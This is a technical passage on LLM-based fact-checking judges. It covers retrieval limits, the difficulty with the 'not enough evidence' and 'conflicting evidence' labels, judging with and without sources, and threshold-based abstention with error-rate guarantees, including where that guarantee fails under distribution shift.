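None of these methods recovered the 17 to 29 points lost with the full collections. The agent came closest. Compared with a single search, it scored 4 points higher on FEVER and 6 higher on AVeriTeC, but 5 lower on FEVER 2.0. All three differences could be due to chance. The agent also used eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the difference was −1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to +2.1. In a rerun that reduced random variation, the method that looked for a missing fact gained one to four points.

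Small differences mean little here, because the system did not always give the same verdict twice. When the researchers repeated the single search, 32 of the 293 verdicts changed, even though the judge received an identical request for all but one claim.

The first search failed to find complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims, which left evidence for the extra searches to find, but the two follow-up methods completed it for at most three claims in each dataset. SAGE's repeated searches helped its judge much more, so the benefit of extra searching may depend on the model, the questions and the search engine. All the search tests here used one 9B model, and a stronger model might plan better searches. The researchers had also used the 293 claims while developing the system, and the searches covered closed archives instead of the live web.

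In the comparison of ten judges, the 9B model abstained on 17 of the 215 claims that the evidence supported or refuted, fewer than any other judge. Larger models from the same family abstained on 28 and 37. These counts give some idea of how much the model matters, but the test used an earlier prompt and nobody checked whether the evidence was sufficient.

A developer could repeat this diagnosis with little extra work by saving three things for each claim: the passages that reached the judge, the judge's verdict before any rules were applied, and the final verdict. The developer would also need a set of claims with known evidence, which is harder to assemble for obscure subjects.

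### The labels that systems rarely get right

In 2025, Akhtar and colleagues organized a competition in which seven systems checked 1,000 new AVeriTeC claims. A system earned credit for a claim only if its verdict was right and it had retrieved more than half of the reference evidence. The best system scored 0.33 overall, but no system scored above 0.1 on claims labeled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

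That result is based on few claims, since only 42 (4.2%) had the first label and 17 (1.7%) had the second. The best score on conflicting evidence, 0.06, amounts to about one claim. Because about 72% of the claims were refuted, a system could score better by rarely using the other labels, and some teams never used these two. The systems also had to run on a single graphics card, which ruled out the strongest models.

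Poor search only partly explains the scores. People read evidence the systems had retrieved and gave their own verdicts. The systems had declared the claim supported or refuted in 70% of the cases where a person found the evidence insufficient, and in 88% of the cases where a person found it conflicting, though this second sample was small.

The problem has lasted for several years. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports near-zero scores on the conflicting-evidence label, which applies to under 7% of the training claims. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports that every system in the successor competition, which includes images, again scored close to zero on both labels.

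Newer models do better but still make the mistake. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four recent models all the annotated evidence for 150 AVeriTeC claims with conflicting evidence. The prompt explained the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples. Depending on the model, 21% to 48% of the claims were still labeled supported or refuted (29% for GPT-5.6 Terra). With a prompt that only named the labels, the rates rose to 59% to 64%.

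When Xu asked two of the models separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, they identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### Judging without the source

A judge that finds no evidence may fall back on its own knowledge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested how well this works by having three models judge 1,100 claims, first without the source document and then with it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge catches and the share of good claims it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

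The choice of model hardly mattered. Without the document, the three models' scores were within about 0.02 of one another, even though Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the document, false alarms on supported claims fell from 43% to 15%. The balanced accuracies imply that the share of unsupported claims caught rose by less, from somewhat under 60% to a little over 70%. So the document helped mainly by making the judge reject fewer supported claims.

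One of their examples is an unjustified abstention. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the model replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include this information. In fact, one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The judge approved the answer three times out of three when it couldn't see the passages, presumably because the answer sounded careful, but caught the mistake when it could. A judge therefore needs the evidence to assess abstentions as well as claims.

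Giving a judge the wrong document can be worse than giving it none. On a set of answers based on retrieved passages, the judge made 12.4 false complaints per correct answer without a source, 7.5 with the right one, and 20.9 when Kumar and colleagues substituted a source from a different question. A search that returns a page about the wrong person could have a similar effect.

### Judge, search or abstain

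If a judge could tell when it was likely to be wrong, it could abstain only then. In August 2026, the team behind SAGE proposed a way to do this with a limit on the error rate. The method in Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, has three steps:

1. The judge decides from memory whether an answer is true or false. If its uncertainty is below a first threshold, the program accepts the verdict.
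2. Otherwise, the program searches the web for the question and gives the judge the top three results. If the judge's uncertainty is now below a second threshold, the program accepts the new verdict.
3. If not, the judge abstains.

The program measures uncertainty from the probabilities that the model gives to the words "True" and "False". Uncertainty is low if they are 99% and 1%, and highest if they are 50% each.

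To set the thresholds, the developer runs the judge on questions with known answers and chooses a limit, such as an error rate of 10% among accepted verdicts. Because an observed error rate under the limit could be luck, the method uses the standard Clopper–Pearson bound to calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 16% for 10 errors in 100 accepted verdicts and about 12% for 100 errors in 1,000. The program picks the pair of thresholds that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this bound under the limit.

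In the tests, the average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the limit for every judge and set of questions. The next table shows the share of verdicts accepted when Qwen3-8B both wrote and judged the answers. Badshah and colleagues call this share "coverage", which is different from the chance of finding support for a true claim.

| Questions | 20% limit, memory only | 20% limit, with search | 20% limit, with search, strict bound | 10% limit, with search |
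|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% | 63% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% | 2% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Search helped a lot, especially on PopQA, which includes many little-known people and things. So the method can work on obscure subjects if the web has the answer. But a 20% error limit allows up to one in five accepted verdicts to be wrong. With the limit at 5%, this judge accepted 12% of verdicts on TriviaQA and almost none on the other three sets.

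The guarantee also holds only for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the program tries many pairs, and one may pass by luck. The strict version corrects for this and accepts far fewer verdicts on the two harder sets. The correction is probably too cautious, since neighboring thresholds accept almost the same verdicts, but only the strict version has the full mathematical guarantee. A small language model also graded the answers against the reference answers, so the error rate depends partly on that model.

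### Why the guarantee may not carry over

The guarantee covers the average of all accepted verdicts, on questions like those used to set the thresholds. In an invented example, a developer sets the thresholds with 1,000 questions, 900 of them about well-documented subjects. Among the verdicts the judge accepts, 5% are wrong on well-documented subjects and 40% are wrong on poorly documented ones, where a page about the wrong person can make it confident. The developer then uses the same thresholds for a service where 90% of the questions are about poorly documented subjects.

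| Use | Subjects | Questions | Accepted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the thresholds | Well documented | 900 | 800 | 40 |
| Setting the thresholds | Poorly documented | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| New service | Well documented | 100 | 89 | 4 |
| New service | Poorly documented | 900 | 450 | 180 |

In the first set, 60 of 850 accepted verdicts (7%) are wrong. The upper bound on the error rate is just under 9%, so the thresholds pass a 10% limit. On the new service, 184 of 539 (34%) are wrong. The judge is as accurate as before on each kind of subject, but a larger share of the accepted verdicts are now about poorly documented ones. Even in the first set, the error rate on poorly documented subjects was 40%, although the overall rate stayed within the guaranteed limit.

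Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that the developer must set new thresholds if the task changes. They also tested a milder change by repeating the searches three months later. Many of the pages were different, but the error rates stayed below their limits. Ordinary turnover on the web may therefore be manageable, but a move to obscure subjects is a much larger change.

The obvious remedy is to set separate thresholds for poorly documented subjects, using questions with known answers about those subjects. Certifying an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 accepted verdicts if the judge makes no mistakes, and at least 46 if it makes one. Collecting that many is feasible for one language or field, but would be a lot of work for every combination of country, language and subject.

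Separate thresholds also won't help if the judge's confidence doesn't reflect whether it is right. An older panel of judges that Xu tested had a mean confidence of 0.96 when it rejected the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, although the evidence conflicted. No confidence threshold that Xu tried reliably separated such errors from correct verdicts.

### Where abstentions pile up

Suppose the developer does set separate thresholds, but no threshold passes for the poorly documented subjects. In the first set of 1,000 questions, the judge now accepts 800 verdicts on well-documented subjects and none on the others. It still judges 80% of the answers with an error rate of 5%, so the overall figures look good even though answers on poorly documented subjects are no longer checked automatically.

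Leaving these abstentions out of the score or counting them as errors would hide how accurate the model is on those subjects. Having people review them is better, but half of the 200 answers to review would be about poorly documented subjects, and reviewers who know the right languages and places may be hard to find. Badshah and colleagues describe abstentions as cases for human review but didn't include that review in their tests.

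In practice, a judge can abstain much more often on one dataset than on another. At the 10% limit, the same judge accepted 63% of its verdicts on TriviaQA and 4% on HotpotQA. All the questions were in English, so these results don't measure how abstention varies by language or region.

Even when several judges are used, they may abstain on the same claims. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges the same evidence on 215 claims that had a definite answer. No judge abstained on 76 of the claims, but at least seven abstained on 26. AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims, supplied 40% of the 215 claims and 58% of the 26, so these shared abstentions were more common on real-world claims.

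Developers could at least make such gaps visible by publishing abstention rates for each language, region and field. They could also have people with local knowledge check a random sample of the abstentions. With a sample of 100, they could estimate the model's error rate on those answers to within about 10 percentage points.

Those people could also record why the checker abstained. The company-research systems left fields blank for real companies even when a public page had the answer. A better search could fill those blanks, but if the only record is in a registry office in Dakar, somebody has to go there or ask the company.
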